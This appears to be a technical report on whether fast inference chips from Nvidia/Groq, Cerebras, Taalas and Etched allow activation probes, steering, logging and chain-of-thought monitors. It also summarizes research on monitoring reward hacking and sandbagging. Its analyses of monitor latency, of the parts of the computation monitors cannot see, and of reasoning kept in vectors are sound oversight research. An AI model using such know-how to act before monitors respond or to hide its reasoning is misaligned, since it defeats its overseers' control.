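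Each chip has only 500 MB of memory, so even a small addition to a model could matter. DeepSeek R1, a large open-weight reasoning model, is a useful test case. It has 61 layers, and its residual stream vectors contain 7,168 numbers. The table assumes two bytes for each probe weight. The small neural-network probe is a two-layer network of width 100 with ten attention heads, the same dimensions as in the earlier Llama 2 13B example.

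| Monitor | Weights | Memory | Share of one chip's SRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on one layer | 7,168 | 14 KB | 0.003% |
| Linear probe on all 61 layers | 437,000 | 0.87 MB | 0.17% |
| Neural-network probe on one layer | 729,000 | 1.5 MB | 0.3% |
| Neural-network probe on all 61 layers | 44 million | 89 MB | 18% |
| Monitor model with 4 billion one-byte weights | 4 billion | 4 GB | 800% (eight chips) |

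Even the largest set of probes is tiny compared with the model. R1's feed-forward networks have 669 billion weights. StorageReview estimates that they would fill about five LPX racks, but at one byte per weight they need 669 GB and five racks have only 640 GB of SRAM, so six is a safer estimate. The 89 MB of probes would take up about 0.01% of the six racks' SRAM. The compiler would also place each layer's probe near that layer, so no single chip would have to hold them all.

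Probes also need some memory for each conversation, but a design like Google's rolling-means probe needs less than a kilobyte. SRAM is a much tighter limit for tools that use whole models. A verbalizer, which describes activations in words, is as large as the model it describes, so adding one would roughly double the number of racks needed.

Storing activations is also difficult. Saving the residual stream after each of the 61 layers takes 874 KB per token at 16-bit precision. An empty chip could hold these activations for about 570 tokens, so a log would have to leave the chip almost as fast as the program produced it.

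### What GPUs do during decode

Nvidia sells the LPX as an addition to its Rubin GPUs, and the operator chooses how to divide the work between them. In its August technical description, Nvidia presents three arrangements.

| Arrangement | What passes between GPUs and Groq chips | Where the main model's activations are during decode |
|---|---|---|
| Groq chips do all of decode | The prompt's KV cache, once per turn | Groq chips only |
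| GPUs do attention, Groq chips do the feed-forward networks | Activations, once per full-attention layer | Both |
| Groq chips run a draft model, GPUs run the main model | Draft tokens | GPUs only |

GPUs handle the main model's prefill in all three arrangements. A probe that reads only the user's prompt, like the ones Google tested for Gemini, could therefore run on a GPU with the methods that already work there. The arrangement matters for probes that read the answer.

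The third arrangement is the easiest to monitor, because the GPUs run the whole main model and check every token the draft model suggests. EAGLE-3 gives other vendors a commercial reason to expose activations, but Nvidia doesn't have that reason here because the draft model receives no hidden states from the main model.

The second arrangement, called attention–FFN disaggregation, is Nvidia's main proposal for very large models. It keeps attention and the growing KV cache on the GPUs, which have plenty of memory, and moves the feed-forward networks, which need only a fixed set of weights, to the Groq chips. In each layer, the GPU adds the attention output to the residual stream to get m, then sends the result to the Groq chips. They run the feed-forward network and return its output to the GPU, which adds it to m to get h′, the residual stream for the next layer. Nvidia confirms in an earlier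 description of the system that the processors exchange intermediate activations for every token, coordinated by software called Dynamo. Patel and colleagues add that many large models have several feed-forward networks, called experts, to choose from in each layer. The GPU sends a token's vector to the selected experts, which return their outputs to the same GPU.

### Reading at the link, or beside it

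Nvidia doesn't discuss monitoring in these descriptions, but the GPU seems a natural place for it. The GPU needs h′, or a normalized version of it, to compute the next layer's attention. The vector that most probes read must therefore return to the GPU, where it arrives in memory that software can access. An engineer could attach a probe there without changing the program on the Groq chips.

Nvidia hasn't said which processor adds the feed-forward output to m. If the GPU does the addition, the complete residual stream is available there. If the Groq chips do both the addition and the normalization, the GPU might receive only norm(h′). A probe could still use that vector, but it would have to be trained on normalized vectors because normalization changes the scale.

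Speed would be a concern for probes that read many layers. According to xpu.pub's *What the Heck is a Groq?*, a system that combines GPUs and Groq chips can serve a user at 1,000 tokens per second. For a 61-layer model without speculative decoding, this leaves about 16 microseconds per layer for attention, the feed-forward network and the round trip between the chips. One extra microsecond on the GPU at every layer would slow generation by about 6%, while the same delay at a single layer would slow it by 0.1%. The GPU couldn't simply run the probe while waiting for the Groq chips, because it uses that time to process another group of requests.

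A probe could also read the vectors on the link itself. Patel and colleagues report that the FPGAs convert the Groq chips' signals to Ethernet, the standard used in data-centre networks. Equipment on the network, or a modified FPGA, could copy the vectors as they pass. This might suit an outside auditor who doesn't want to rely on the operator's serving software. But the equipment would have to decode the number format, match each vector to a user's request and ignore the duplicates sent to different experts. The GPU's software already has most of the information needed to do this, so the operator would find it easier to put the probe there.

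A monitor at either point would miss some of the computation. The values inside the feed-forward networks stay on the Groq chips, which matters for research on individual neurons but not for most probes. The loss is greater in models that use full attention in only some layers and limit the rest to a short stretch of preceding text. Nvidia says data crosses once per full-attention layer, so the remaining layers presumably run entirely on the Groq chips. In a 60-layer model with full attention in every sixth layer, the GPU would receive only ten of the 60 residual stream vectors. Anthropic's probes became less accurate when they read fewer layers.

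When the Groq chips handle all of decode, no activations pass between them and the GPUs. Nvidia probably used this arrangement to reach the record speed on Gemma 4 31B, since it attributes the result to fast access to SRAM across the rack and says it split both the weights and the KV cache between chips. If so, the fastest arrangement would also be the hardest to monitor, because a probe that reads activations while the answer is generated would have to be part of the Groq program.

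### Logging and steering from the Groq chips

Activations can be exported from each Groq chip over a 100-gigabit link (about 12.5 GB per second) to an FPGA, which connects the chip to the host computer. Logging every layer of R1 for one user at 1,000 tokens per second would produce 0.87 GB per second, spread over many chips, so there is enough capacity for a few users. With many users, the operator would have to choose which layers or conversations to log, as on a GPU.

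When logging falls behind on a GPU, the export tool DMI-Lib can make the model wait until there is room for more data. A Groq program can't pause halfway through its schedule to let the log catch up, because the links have no hardware flow control. The FPGA would have to store the excess data, or the host would have to delay the start of the next step. Patel and colleagues put the memory attached to each FPGA at up to 256 GB, enough for R1's activations from about 290,000 tokens, but the operator may already be using that memory for the KV cache.

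Steering should also be possible. When the GPUs do attention, they can add the steering vector to the residual stream before computing the next layer. When the Groq chips do all of decode, the engineer has to compile the addition into the program, with the vector and its strength at fixed addresses in SRAM. The host could then change those numbers between steps, as on a TPU, through the mechanism that loads the model's weights. Both methods are deductions from the design, and nobody appears to have demonstrated either.

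The hardware therefore seems to pass all four access tests for probes and steering. It also seems to pass them for logging if the operator saves only part of the data. The result of the second test, whether the operator's software can reach the value, depends on who the operator is.

### Who has access

Nvidia has the most access because it controls the Groq compiler and Dynamo. It could add a reading point in any of the three arrangements.

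A developer who runs a model on an LPX may have much less access. With earlier Groq chips, developers could use the compiler directly, and Groq (2022) also offered a programming interface for finer control of the chip. Nvidia now supports the chips through CUDA, its standard programming platform, and StorageReview describes the transfer of work to them as transparent, meaning that developers don't have to manage it. As a result, developers may never see the program the Groq chips run, and Nvidia hasn't said whether they can add outputs to it. They can presumably change the GPU code, so access to the Groq compiler matters most when the Groq chips do all of decode.

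Nvidia could provide this access without changing the chip. Qualcomm's *Get intermediate layer outputs* describes a compiler feature that does this for another inference chip. The engineer names the intermediate values to save, and the program returns them with the model's normal outputs. Nvidia is offering the LPX first to companies that build or serve models, and those with large orders may be able to request a similar option.

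Cloud customers will probably have no access to activations. Nebius says developers will reach the LPX through the programming interface they already use, which exchanges text, so a monitor model is the only one of these tools they could run themselves.

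## Cerebras: reading the chain of thought and running monitor models at high speed

Monitor models and chain-of-thought inspection need only text, so they work with any chip that can serve a language model. But Cerebras, a chip company, serves some of OpenAI's models at hundreds or thousands of tokens per second, and an AI agent running that fast could take several actions before a slow monitor had read the first. Fast chips may also change how much reasoning a model writes, and therefore how much a monitor has to read.

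### One model on 59 wafers

Chip makers usually cut a silicon wafer into many separate chips, but Cerebras uses the whole wafer as a single processor. According to Cerebras (2026), its WSE-3 has 900,000 cores and 44 GB of SRAM, which the cores can read at a combined 21 petabytes per second. That is as much SRAM as 88 of Nvidia's Groq 3 chips.

The largest models still don't fit on one wafer. Chieng (2026), in *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras*, explains the layout using Kimi K3, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion parameters in 93 layers:

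1. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights take up 1.5 TB, or about 16 GB per layer.
2. Twenty-four layers use full attention and need a KV cache. Each gets its own wafer, which leaves 28 GB for the cache.
3. The other 69 layers use linear attention, which replaces the growing cache with a small, fixed-size state for each request. Two of these layers fit on a wafer, so they need 35 wafers.
4. The model therefore needs 59 wafers in total.

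The weights stay in place while each token's activations travel from wafer to wafer, until the last wafer produces the next token. Each hop takes about 2 microseconds, so 58 hops take about 0.12 milliseconds. Meanwhile, each wafer works on a different request or small group of requests, so none sits idle. Chieng gives a speed of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens per second or more for models of this size.

The fastest of OpenAI's models on Cerebras is gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model that Cerebras says runs at 3,000 tokens per second (insideHPC, *Cerebras Reports 3,000 Tokens Per Second Inference on OpenAI gpt-oss-120b Model*, 2025). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* presents a small programming model that runs at more than 1,000 tokens per second. OpenAI then moved a much larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to the same hardware. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes a limited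 preview, launched in August, that runs this model at up to 750 tokens per second. OpenAI says this is up to 14 times the standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens per second. Cerebras says the model has the same weights, numerical precision and reasoning settings as the standard version.

Cerebras expects these speeds to rise quickly. Cerebras (2026) announced the CS-4, a system with three faster wafers, and planned the first shipments for the third quarter of 2026. SemiAnalysis expects the CS-4 to reach nearly 4,000 tokens per second per user on leading models. Cerebras' *Ultrafast Frontier Inference* (2026) sets a target of up to 5,000 tokens per second for models like GPT-5.6 Sol on the next system, the CS-5, in 2027.

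### Reading tensors in training and in inference

Cerebras documents a way to read intermediate values, but only for training. *Summarize Scalars And Tensors*, a page of its training manual, describes a function that saves any tensor (an array of numbers, such as a matrix of activations). The engineer adds one line to the model's code. The software then marks the tensor as an output of the compiled program, fetches its value at every logging step and writes it to a file. This is much the same as returning an activation from a compiled program on a TPU.

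As on other chips, reading a value can interfere with fusion, so adding the line that reads it may change the compiled program. The manual says the computation should otherwise be identical, and warns that large tensors can exhaust the host machines' memory. The wafer can therefore materialize an activation and send it off the chip, at least during training.

The public inference service offers nothing comparable. Cerebras' *Chat Completions* lists fields for the answer, the reasoning text, timings and, on request, the probabilities of up to 20 candidate tokens at each position, but none for activations. Customers can raise or lower a particular token's score just before the model picks one, which is enough to ban a word. But this changes only the model's final scores, while a steering vector acts inside the layers.

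OpenAI may have more access than these customers, but neither company has said whether OpenAI can compile a probe into GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says Codex-Spark runs in the same production serving stack as its other models. Text monitors built into that stack could presumably cover the Cerebras models too, but a shared stack isn't evidence that OpenAI can read their activations.

Activations also leave the wafer during normal operation. Chieng says they can cross between wafers over Ethernet, using a standard method of copying data directly between machines' memories. If each of the 58 links in the Kimi K3 example carries the complete residual stream, a monitor on the network could read it after 58 of the 93 layers. The monitor would have to match each vector to the right request, as on a GPU. The CS-4 also offers direct links between wafers with no network switch, which would remove one obvious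 place to copy the activations. Nobody appears to have published a test of a probe on either kind of link.

A simpler place for a probe may be the processor that reads the prompt. *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* (Talpade, 2026) describes a production service for gpt-oss-120b in which AMD GPUs handle prefill and Cerebras systems handle decode. This setup produced five times as many tokens per megawatt as Cerebras systems alone. Cerebras also sells it to other operators, who can use its prefill software with vLLM or SGLang, or supply their own. Probes for vLLM and SGLang already exist, so an operator could probably monitor prompts during prefill, although most published tests used Nvidia hardware.

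Activations from the answer are harder to reach, because the wafers compute them. They might become available one turn late, because customers have to resend the conversation with every request and the GPUs may process the previous answer as part of the next prompt. The GPUs wouldn't reprocess that answer if the system reused the KV cache from the earlier turn, and they would never process the last answer in a conversation.

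### How far a model gets before a monitor stops it

Text is much easier to obtain. Cerebras streams the reasoning and the answer in separate fields as the model generates them. For a few models, including gpt-oss-120b, customers can choose a "hidden" format that omits the reasoning, though the model still generates it. An operator who inspects the reasoning has to avoid that setting.

Suppose a model writes r tokens per second and a monitor model checks them in blocks of B tokens. The monitor reads each block by prefill, then writes a short verdict. The delay between the end of the block and the verdict is

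D = c + B/p + v/g

where c is the time spent on the network and in queues, p is the monitor's prefill speed, v is the number of tokens in the verdict and g is the speed at which the monitor writes them. In the worst case, the harmful text starts at the beginning of a block. The model then writes B + rD tokens before the monitor can stop it.

Neither OpenAI nor Cerebras has published the delay of a monitor running alongside these models, so the following speeds and delays for the model and monitor are assumptions. The model writes 2,000 tokens per second. The monitor spends 10 milliseconds on the network and in queues, reads 20,000 tokens per second and writes a 10-token verdict at 2,000 tokens per second. Cerebras' manual for its service includes a sample reply from gpt-oss-120b with measured timings of this order. The request waited 4.6 milliseconds in a queue, and the model read 69 tokens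 in 3.8 milliseconds and wrote 59 tokens in 40 milliseconds. This is one short sample rather than a benchmark, and reading speed could be quite different for longer text.

With these values, the worst case is 30 + 1.1B tokens. The last column assumes an agent that writes 200 tokens per action and uses tools that respond instantly.

| Block size (tokens) | Time to write the block | Monitor's delay | Tokens written before a stop | Equivalent number of actions |
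|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 ms | 16 ms | 52 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 50 ms | 20 ms | 140 | 0.7 |
| 500 | 250 ms | 40 ms | 580 | 2.9 |
| 2,000 | 1 s | 115 ms | 2,230 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 5 s | 515 ms | 11,030 | 55 |

Real tools take time to respond, and the model usually waits for them. The monitor can catch up during that wait, so the number of actions would often be lower.

With large blocks, most of the delay comes from waiting for the block to fill, so a faster monitor barely reduces it. SemiAnalysis gives 100 tokens per second as a realistic speed for leading models on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. If the monitor wrote its verdict at that speed, the worst-case delay would rise from 2,230 to 2,420 tokens with 2,000-token blocks, but from 140 to 330 tokens with 100-token blocks.

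Very small blocks create other problems. With 20-token blocks, a new block arrives every 10 milliseconds, before the monitor has finished checking the previous one, so the checks have to overlap. The monitor also needs the earlier conversation as context for each block. A KV cache lets it process only the new tokens each time. Without one, checking a 20,000-token transcript in 100-token blocks would mean processing about 2 million tokens.

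More checks also produce more false alarms. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags one harmless block in a thousand, regardless of block size, and the errors are independent. A harmless 20,000-token transcript would have a 1% chance of triggering an alarm with 2,000-token blocks, 18% with 100-token blocks and 63% with 20-token blocks. Real errors tend to cluster in the same conversations, so the increase would probably be smaller, but an operator would still need a stricter threshold for small blocks.

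The monitor's own reasoning can matter more than any of this. If the monitor writes 500 tokens of reasoning before its verdict and runs at the same speed as the model it watches, the model writes another 500 tokens in the meantime, however fast the two run. If the monitor runs on a GPU at 100 tokens per second while the model runs at 2,000, the model writes another 10,000 tokens, or 50 actions' worth.

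An operator can avoid most of this delay by asking the monitor for a one-token verdict, "yes" or "no", and using ordinary software to compare the probabilities of the two. On Cerebras this requires a model that can skip its reasoning, such as Gemma 4 31B, since gpt-oss-120b always reasons first. Nearly all of such a monitor's running time is prefill, which GPUs do well, so only a monitor that has to reason needs a wafer built for fast decode.

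### Holding actions or reviewing them later

Counting tokens overstates the danger, because private reasoning does no harm until it leads to an action or reaches a user. An operator can let the model write freely but hold each action until the monitor has approved it. If the monitor has been reading the reasoning in 100-token blocks, it has only the last block left to check when the action is ready. Checking that block takes 20 milliseconds in the example.

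Waiting for the monitor causes a larger relative slowdown on a fast chip. At 2,000 tokens per second, a 200-token action takes 100 milliseconds to write, so the wait adds 20%. At the standard speed of GPT-5.6 Sol, the same action takes about 3.7 seconds and the wait adds 0.5%. If the agent also spends a second running each command, the slowdown on the fast chip falls to about 2%. A monitor that wrote 500 tokens of reasoning first would take 265 milliseconds and add about 24%, even with the one-second command.

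This could put commercial pressure on safety checks. Customers pay for Ultrafast mode to get speed, and a 265-millisecond check that they would hardly notice on a GPU could take away much of that speed. An operator could reduce the delay by holding only actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting files or sending data to an outside server. A first check that uses little compute and passes uncertain cases to a larger model, as Anthropic's classifier system does, would also shorten the average wait.

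After-the-fact review adds no delay. The reviewing model can be large and slow, read the whole transcript at once, and run when computing capacity is cheap. It suits problems that develop over many conversations, such as a customer repeatedly seeking help with malware. But it can't prevent the first harmful action. If the review began one minute late, a model running at 2,000 tokens per second would already have written 120,000 tokens, enough for 600 actions if its tools respond instantly. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about six hours to read that much, so people can inspect only samples or the passages a monitor has flagged.

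*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) says that OpenAI uses chain-of-thought monitoring to detect reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task) and other misbehaviour, including in internal agent deployments. The paper doesn't say whether the monitor checks actions before they run or afterwards, how often it catches something, or which chips the agents run on. This is evidence that OpenAI finds the method useful in practice, but not that the method works at Cerebras' speeds.

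### How much the written reasoning reveals

A fast monitor is useful only if the reasoning text reveals what the model is doing. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), from many of the main AI companies and safety organisations, call monitoring this text a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. OpenAI has since tried to measure how well reasoning text can be monitored.

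OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a property of a model's behaviour that someone cares about. The researchers built 13 evaluations covering 24 environments, of three kinds:

- In intervention tests, they change something in the model's situation, such as adding a hint to a question, and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning why the behaviour changed.
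- In process tests, they use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires a particular theorem, and check whether the monitor can identify the steps the model took.
- In outcome tests, they use behaviour that they can measure separately, such as cheating on a programming task, and check whether the monitor can predict it.

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues), the paper behind these results, proposes a score called g-mean². In its basic form, the score is the share of real cases that the monitor flags multiplied by the share of other cases that it doesn't flag. A monitor that gets 90% of both right scores 0.81. One that flags everything scores zero, because the second share is zero.

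In almost every setting, monitors did substantially better when they read the chain of thought than when they saw only actions and final answers. Models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor. Most leading reasoning models were fairly monitorable, but scores were very low on a test of whether models reveal that they are telling users what they want to hear. The evaluations may be less realistic than actual deployments, and models may behave differently if they recognize a test.

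When OpenAI had several monitors read the same GPT-5 Thinking transcripts, larger monitors and those that reasoned for longer also generally did better. In a separate comparison, monitors improved faster with extra reasoning when they could see the chain of thought than when they couldn't. The 500-token monitor's extra delay may therefore improve detection, which is a reason not to dismiss it as too slow.

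The team also tried asking the model a follow-up question after its answer, such as whether it had done "something sketchy", and gave the monitor both the original and the new reasoning. This helped most when the model's original reasoning was very short. Giving the monitor only the model's reply to the question helped less, so the reasoning contained more useful information than the reply. On a fast chip, an operator might be able to ask such a question before allowing an action. Generating a 500-token response would take 0.25 seconds at 2,000 tokens per second, compared with about 9 seconds at 54.

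OpenAI tested two large reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, and found no meaningful loss of monitorability. Guan and colleagues later explained one apparent exception, a score on a test for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) that seemed to fall late in training. The model had largely stopped sandbagging by then, and most of the remaining apparent cases were wrong answers that looked deliberate by chance. A new filter excludes such results, which could otherwise make a model appear harder to monitor only because it misbehaved less.

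The score can be good even if the text doesn't record every step. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that does long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor that knows this can still follow the calculation. The score falls if the model leaves out something the monitor can't fill in, or writes it in a form the monitor can't understand.

These results may not hold for newer models. In the comparison Lindsey cites, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model OpenAI offers on Cerebras.

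### More written reasoning, or less

Fast chips could help text-based oversight by shortening the wait for long reasoning. A 10,000-token chain of thought takes about three minutes to generate at 54 tokens per second, 13 seconds at 750 and 5 seconds at 2,000. Longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor, so an operator could use the extra speed to let models reason at greater length.

OpenAI's measurements suggest doing this with a smaller model that reasons for longer. The team trained a series of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100, then compared them at the same level of ability. A smaller model that reasoned at length could nearly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. This approach takes more computation and slightly lowers ability, a tradeoff OpenAI calls the "monitorability tax". The team didn't count the extra time users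 would wait, which is the drawback that a fast chip reduces most. They trained each model only once, however, and one of the middle-sized models didn't fit the pattern.

It is uncertain whether operators will use fast chips this way. So far, OpenAI has used the speed to deliver faster answers, and GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras keeps the reasoning settings of the standard version. Cerebras also promotes fast tokens as more valuable than slow ones, so customers may have to pay a higher price for each token of additional reasoning. The fivefold gain in tokens per megawatt from using GPUs for prefill should lower the cost of producing fast tokens, but Cerebras doesn't say how much of the saving it will pass on to customers.

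The same hardware also makes very large models more practical, which could make reasoning harder to monitor through the chain of thought. Cerebras says the CS-4 can run models of more than 10 trillion parameters at over 1,000 tokens per second, although it extrapolated this figure from internal tests. A larger model does more computation for each token, so OpenAI's researchers expect that more of its reasoning could take place in activations and less in the text. Their comparison of model sizes fits this explanation, but they didn't look inside the models to confirm it.

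Models tend to write down intermediate results on difficult problems partly because an ordinary transformer can perform only as many consecutive steps per token as its layers allow. To continue a longer calculation, it has to write a token and start again from the first layer. A deeper model can perform more steps before it has to write anything, so a monitor may see fewer of them.

A more radical change would be to stop converting intermediate reasoning into tokens. The model could feed the last layer's output vector back into the first layer as the next input and write text only when it was ready to answer. This would let it pass on much more information at each step. In Llama 2 13B, for example, a residual stream vector takes up about 5,000 times as much space as a token's ID. A monitor that reads text would have access to the question and the answer but none of the reasoning in between.

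Cerebras' hardware could probably run models that reason in vectors rather than text. Its wafers already pass activations to one another, so the last wafer could presumably send a vector back to the first instead of a token. Neither Cerebras nor OpenAI describes such a model running on the system, and fast token generation might even weaken the incentive to build one, because writing out the reasoning would take less time. If developers did adopt such models, operators would have to monitor the vectors, and Cerebras has so far documented how to read those only during training.

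## Taalas and Etched: chips built for one model or one architecture

The chips covered so far all load a model's weights into memory that software can rewrite. Taalas, a Toronto company that AMD bought in November 2026, builds the weights into the circuits instead. On its first chip, the HC1, an engineer can't add a probe by recompiling the model or add a steering vector by editing the weights. Taalas hasn't described any way to read the chip's activations, so the claims below about probes and steering are inferences from its design.

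### How the HC1 holds a model

The HC1 runs only Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Kharya, a Taalas executive, told The Next Platform (2026) that the chip keeps the weights in mask ROM, memory whose contents are fixed during manufacturing. The chip computes directly on that memory. This hardwired part can hold 8 billion parameters. A second area, of ordinary SRAM, holds the KV cache and small adjustments to the model.

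The chip stores weights much more densely than SRAM would. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* reports that the chip has around 53 billion transistors in total. SRAM normally takes six transistors per bit, so storing 8 billion three-bit weights in it would take 144 billion transistors, not counting those needed for arithmetic.

The chip also never fetches weights, the step that slows decode on a GPU. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Bajic, Taalas's co-founder and chief executive, gives a speed of 17,000 tokens per second for one user. The clearest figure for power comes from a weaker source, Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026), which gives 16,960 tokens per second at about 200 watts, or about 12 millijoules and 59 microseconds per token.

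Taalas has said that the HC1 is 73 times as fast as Nvidia's H200, but that figure is for a single user, and a GPU gets much of its efficiency from serving many users at once. The two chips also don't run quite the same model. Bajic says the HC1 mixes 3-bit and 6-bit weights, which makes its answers somewhat worse than those of the GPU version. The second generation, HC2, uses standard 4-bit formats to address this.

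The operator of an HC1 can still set the size of the context window and load low-rank adapters (LoRAs), which are pairs of small matrices that modify the output of a large one. Nexithon Technologies says any bigger change requires a new chip.

Making a Taalas chip for a new model takes less work than designing a chip from scratch. According to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026), a new model requires changes to only two of the chip's 100 or more layers of material. According to the same article, HC2 is aimed at models of about 20 billion parameters. Bajic planned to use HC2 for a frontier model, with deployment in winter. At about 20 billion parameters per chip, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 50 chips.

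AMD (2026) announced its purchase of Taalas on August 6 and completed it on November 17, according to a Korean news report by 박 (2026), *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*. The price was about $2.9 billion in cash and shares, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on certain conditions. AMD plans to build systems that combine Taalas's technology with its Instinct GPUs, but hasn't said how the two kinds of chip would divide the work. If a hardwired chip only drafted tokens for a larger model on the GPUs, the operator could monitor the larger model with existing GPU tools, but those tools couldn't monitor the computation inside a hardwired chip that wrote the answers itself.

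### Fixed weights, hidden activations

Although the HC1's weights are fixed, the chip still computes a new residual stream vector for every token at every layer, and that vector depends on the user's text just as it does on a GPU. But the operator has no known way to access the vector, which may exist only briefly, in registers or on the wires between one layer's circuits and the next. If the designer didn't include a path from there to the edge of the chip, software can't add one.

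The KV cache is an exception, because the chip has to keep it for the whole conversation. Each layer computes its keys and values directly from the normalized residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B they come to 2,048 numbers per layer, compared with 4,096 in the residual stream, so they preserve a good part of the information. They are stored in SRAM, so they pass the first access test, materialization. An engineer could train a probe on them if the host computer can read that part of the SRAM, but Taalas hasn't said whether it can.

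The adapters may offer another route. At the end of the model, the output matrix turns the final vector x into one score for each entry in the vocabulary. Llama 3.1's vocabulary includes a couple of hundred entries that Meta reserved for future use and that the model doesn't normally produce. Suppose the operator loads an adapter that changes only one reserved entry, so that its score becomes

w·x

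where w is the learned vector of a linear probe. The chip would then compute the probe's score along with its ordinary outputs, and the operator would only have to make sure that the model never picked that entry as its next token.

For this to work, the HC1 would have to accept an adapter on its output matrix and return the scores as well as the chosen token. Taalas documents neither. Even then, the probe could read only the last layer, while Google's probes for Gemini read a layer halfway through the model and Anthropic's worked best when they read every layer.

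A probe for the HC1 would also need to be trained on activations that match the chip's. Crude 4-bit compression damaged a probe in the ProbeX tests, and the HC1 compresses most of its weights further. A probe trained on the 16-bit version of Llama might still work, but an engineer should test it on a software copy of the model that uses the HC1's exact weights.

### Getting a signal off the chip

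If a future version had a reading point at every layer, the amount of logged data would depend on what the operator chose to export. It could be calculated the same way as for Llama 3.1 8B on a GPU, using a rate of 17,000 tokens per second.

| What leaves the chip | Per token | Per second |
|---|---|---|
| The token's ID | 3 bytes | 51 kB |
| One probe score | 4 bytes | 68 kB |
| Residual stream, one layer | 8.2 kB | 139 MB |
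| Keys and values, all 32 layers | 131 kB | 2.2 GB |
| Residual stream, all 32 layers | 262 kB | 4.5 GB |

A probe score takes up about as much space as the token it describes, so any chip that can output its text can also output the score. The full log is nearly 90,000 times larger than the text. A PCIe 5.0 link like the H100's could carry the log using about 7% of its capacity. But Bajic lists high-speed input and output among the expensive technologies that Taalas's design avoids, so such a link would add back some of the cost.

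Time is a harder limit than bandwidth. An inline check outside the chip that took 100 microseconds would increase the time per token from 59 to 159 microseconds. To keep up, the probe would have to be a circuit on the chip. Its weights should go in SRAM, because a probe in mask ROM would be as hard to update as the model. A linear probe for one layer needs only 8 kB of SRAM.

HC2 might make it easier to read large models' activations. If a model is spread across 50 chips, equipment between them could copy the residual stream, as it might between Cerebras' wafers. An operator would then have around 50 places to read from without any change to the chips, although Taalas hasn't described how it would connect them.

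Tools that read text work on the HC1 as they do on other hardware, except that the model gets further ahead of them. If a monitor takes 20 milliseconds to check a block of text, a model on the HC1 writes another 340 tokens in that time, compared with 40 at 2,000 tokens per second. The operator can still hold each action until the monitor approves it.

The HC1 could also make a good monitor. Meta's Llama Guard 3, the monitor model that Zhang and colleagues compared with their probes, is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, so a chip of the same size could hold it. At 17,000 tokens per second, a monitor could write 500 tokens of reasoning in 29 milliseconds. Nobody could tamper with its base weights after manufacture, but attackers would have a fixed target, and the operator could respond only with adapters.

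### Etched: a specialized chip that loads its weights

Etched, a startup in San Jose, specializes less narrowly than Taalas. In 2024 it said its first chip, Sohu, would run only transformers. Its June announcement, *Frontier Inference Clusters* (2026), describes a system for "frontier models" in general, including models with many trillions of parameters. The announcement doesn't name the chip or repeat the transformer-only claim.

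According to the announcement, Etched runs the chip's arithmetic circuits at less than half the voltage of most AI chips, which reduces heat and lets it fit more circuits into the same space. It also combines HBM and SRAM into a pool of memory that many chips share over a fast link. Etched said it had contracts worth more than $1 billion and would ship its first racks in the summer of 2026.

HBM and SRAM lose their contents when the power goes off, so an operator must load the weights each time the system starts, and can load different ones. This is the main difference from Taalas. A developer who finds a flaw in the model can retrain it and install the new weights on the same hardware, as on a GPU. The developer can also build an always-on steering vector into those weights, if the chip supports a constant term in the layer where the vector is applied.

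It is less certain whether probes would work. Etched mentions its own "tiling and scheduling algorithms", so software controls at least part of how data moves through the chip, and the shared memory could hold activations. But Etched doesn't say in the announcement whether customers can write their own programs or read intermediate values. Even if the sequence of operations were fixed, an engineer might be able to include a linear probe by adding one row to a weight matrix, since each row produces one dot product. The chip would have to accept the slightly larger matrix and return the extra number.

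### Steering is a change to a bias

To steer a model, an engineer first needs a steering vector, v. A common way to get one is to run the model on two sets of examples, such as prompts it refuses and prompts it answers, average the activations at one layer for each set, and take the difference between the two averages. The serving software then adds αv to the residual stream, where α sets the strength.

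In a transformer, the feed-forward network ends by multiplying an inner vector a by a matrix W. Some models then add a constant vector b, called a bias. With m as the residual stream before the network, the output of the layer is

h′ = m + Wa + b

and with steering it becomes

h′ + αv = m + Wa + (b + αv)

Adding a steering vector is therefore the same as replacing the bias b with b + αv. If the bias is in writable memory, the operator can steer the model by changing 4,096 numbers.

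The Llama models have no biases to overwrite with a steering vector. On a GPU this makes no difference, because an engineer can add the vector with one more operation. On a hardwired chip, the designer would have to include a point where the circuit adds a vector from SRAM. At 16-bit precision, one vector for each of the 32 layers would take up only 262 kB, the same as the KV cache for two tokens. The operator would also need a way to set the steering strength for each request, or every user on the chip would get the same steering.

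The KV cache may offer another way to intervene. In *KV Cache Steering for Inducing Reasoning in Small Language Models*, Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) made small models reason step by step by changing the stored keys and values once, before the answer began. Later tokens read the altered cache through attention, so the method doesn't need to edit the residual stream directly. On the HC1, it would need only write access to SRAM. The chip must have this access internally, but Taalas may not offer it to operators.

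### Why an adapter only approximates a steering vector

The HC1's documented way of changing the model's behaviour is the adapter. If x is the input to a weight matrix W, a low-rank adapter changes the output from Wx to

Wx + B(Ax)

Here A reduces x to a short list of numbers, usually 1 to 64 of them, and B turns that list back into a full-length vector. The length of the list is the adapter's rank.

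To copy a steering vector exactly, the adapter would have to output αv for every input x. It can't, because if B(Ax) = αv for some x, then the input −x gives −αv, which steers the model the opposite way.

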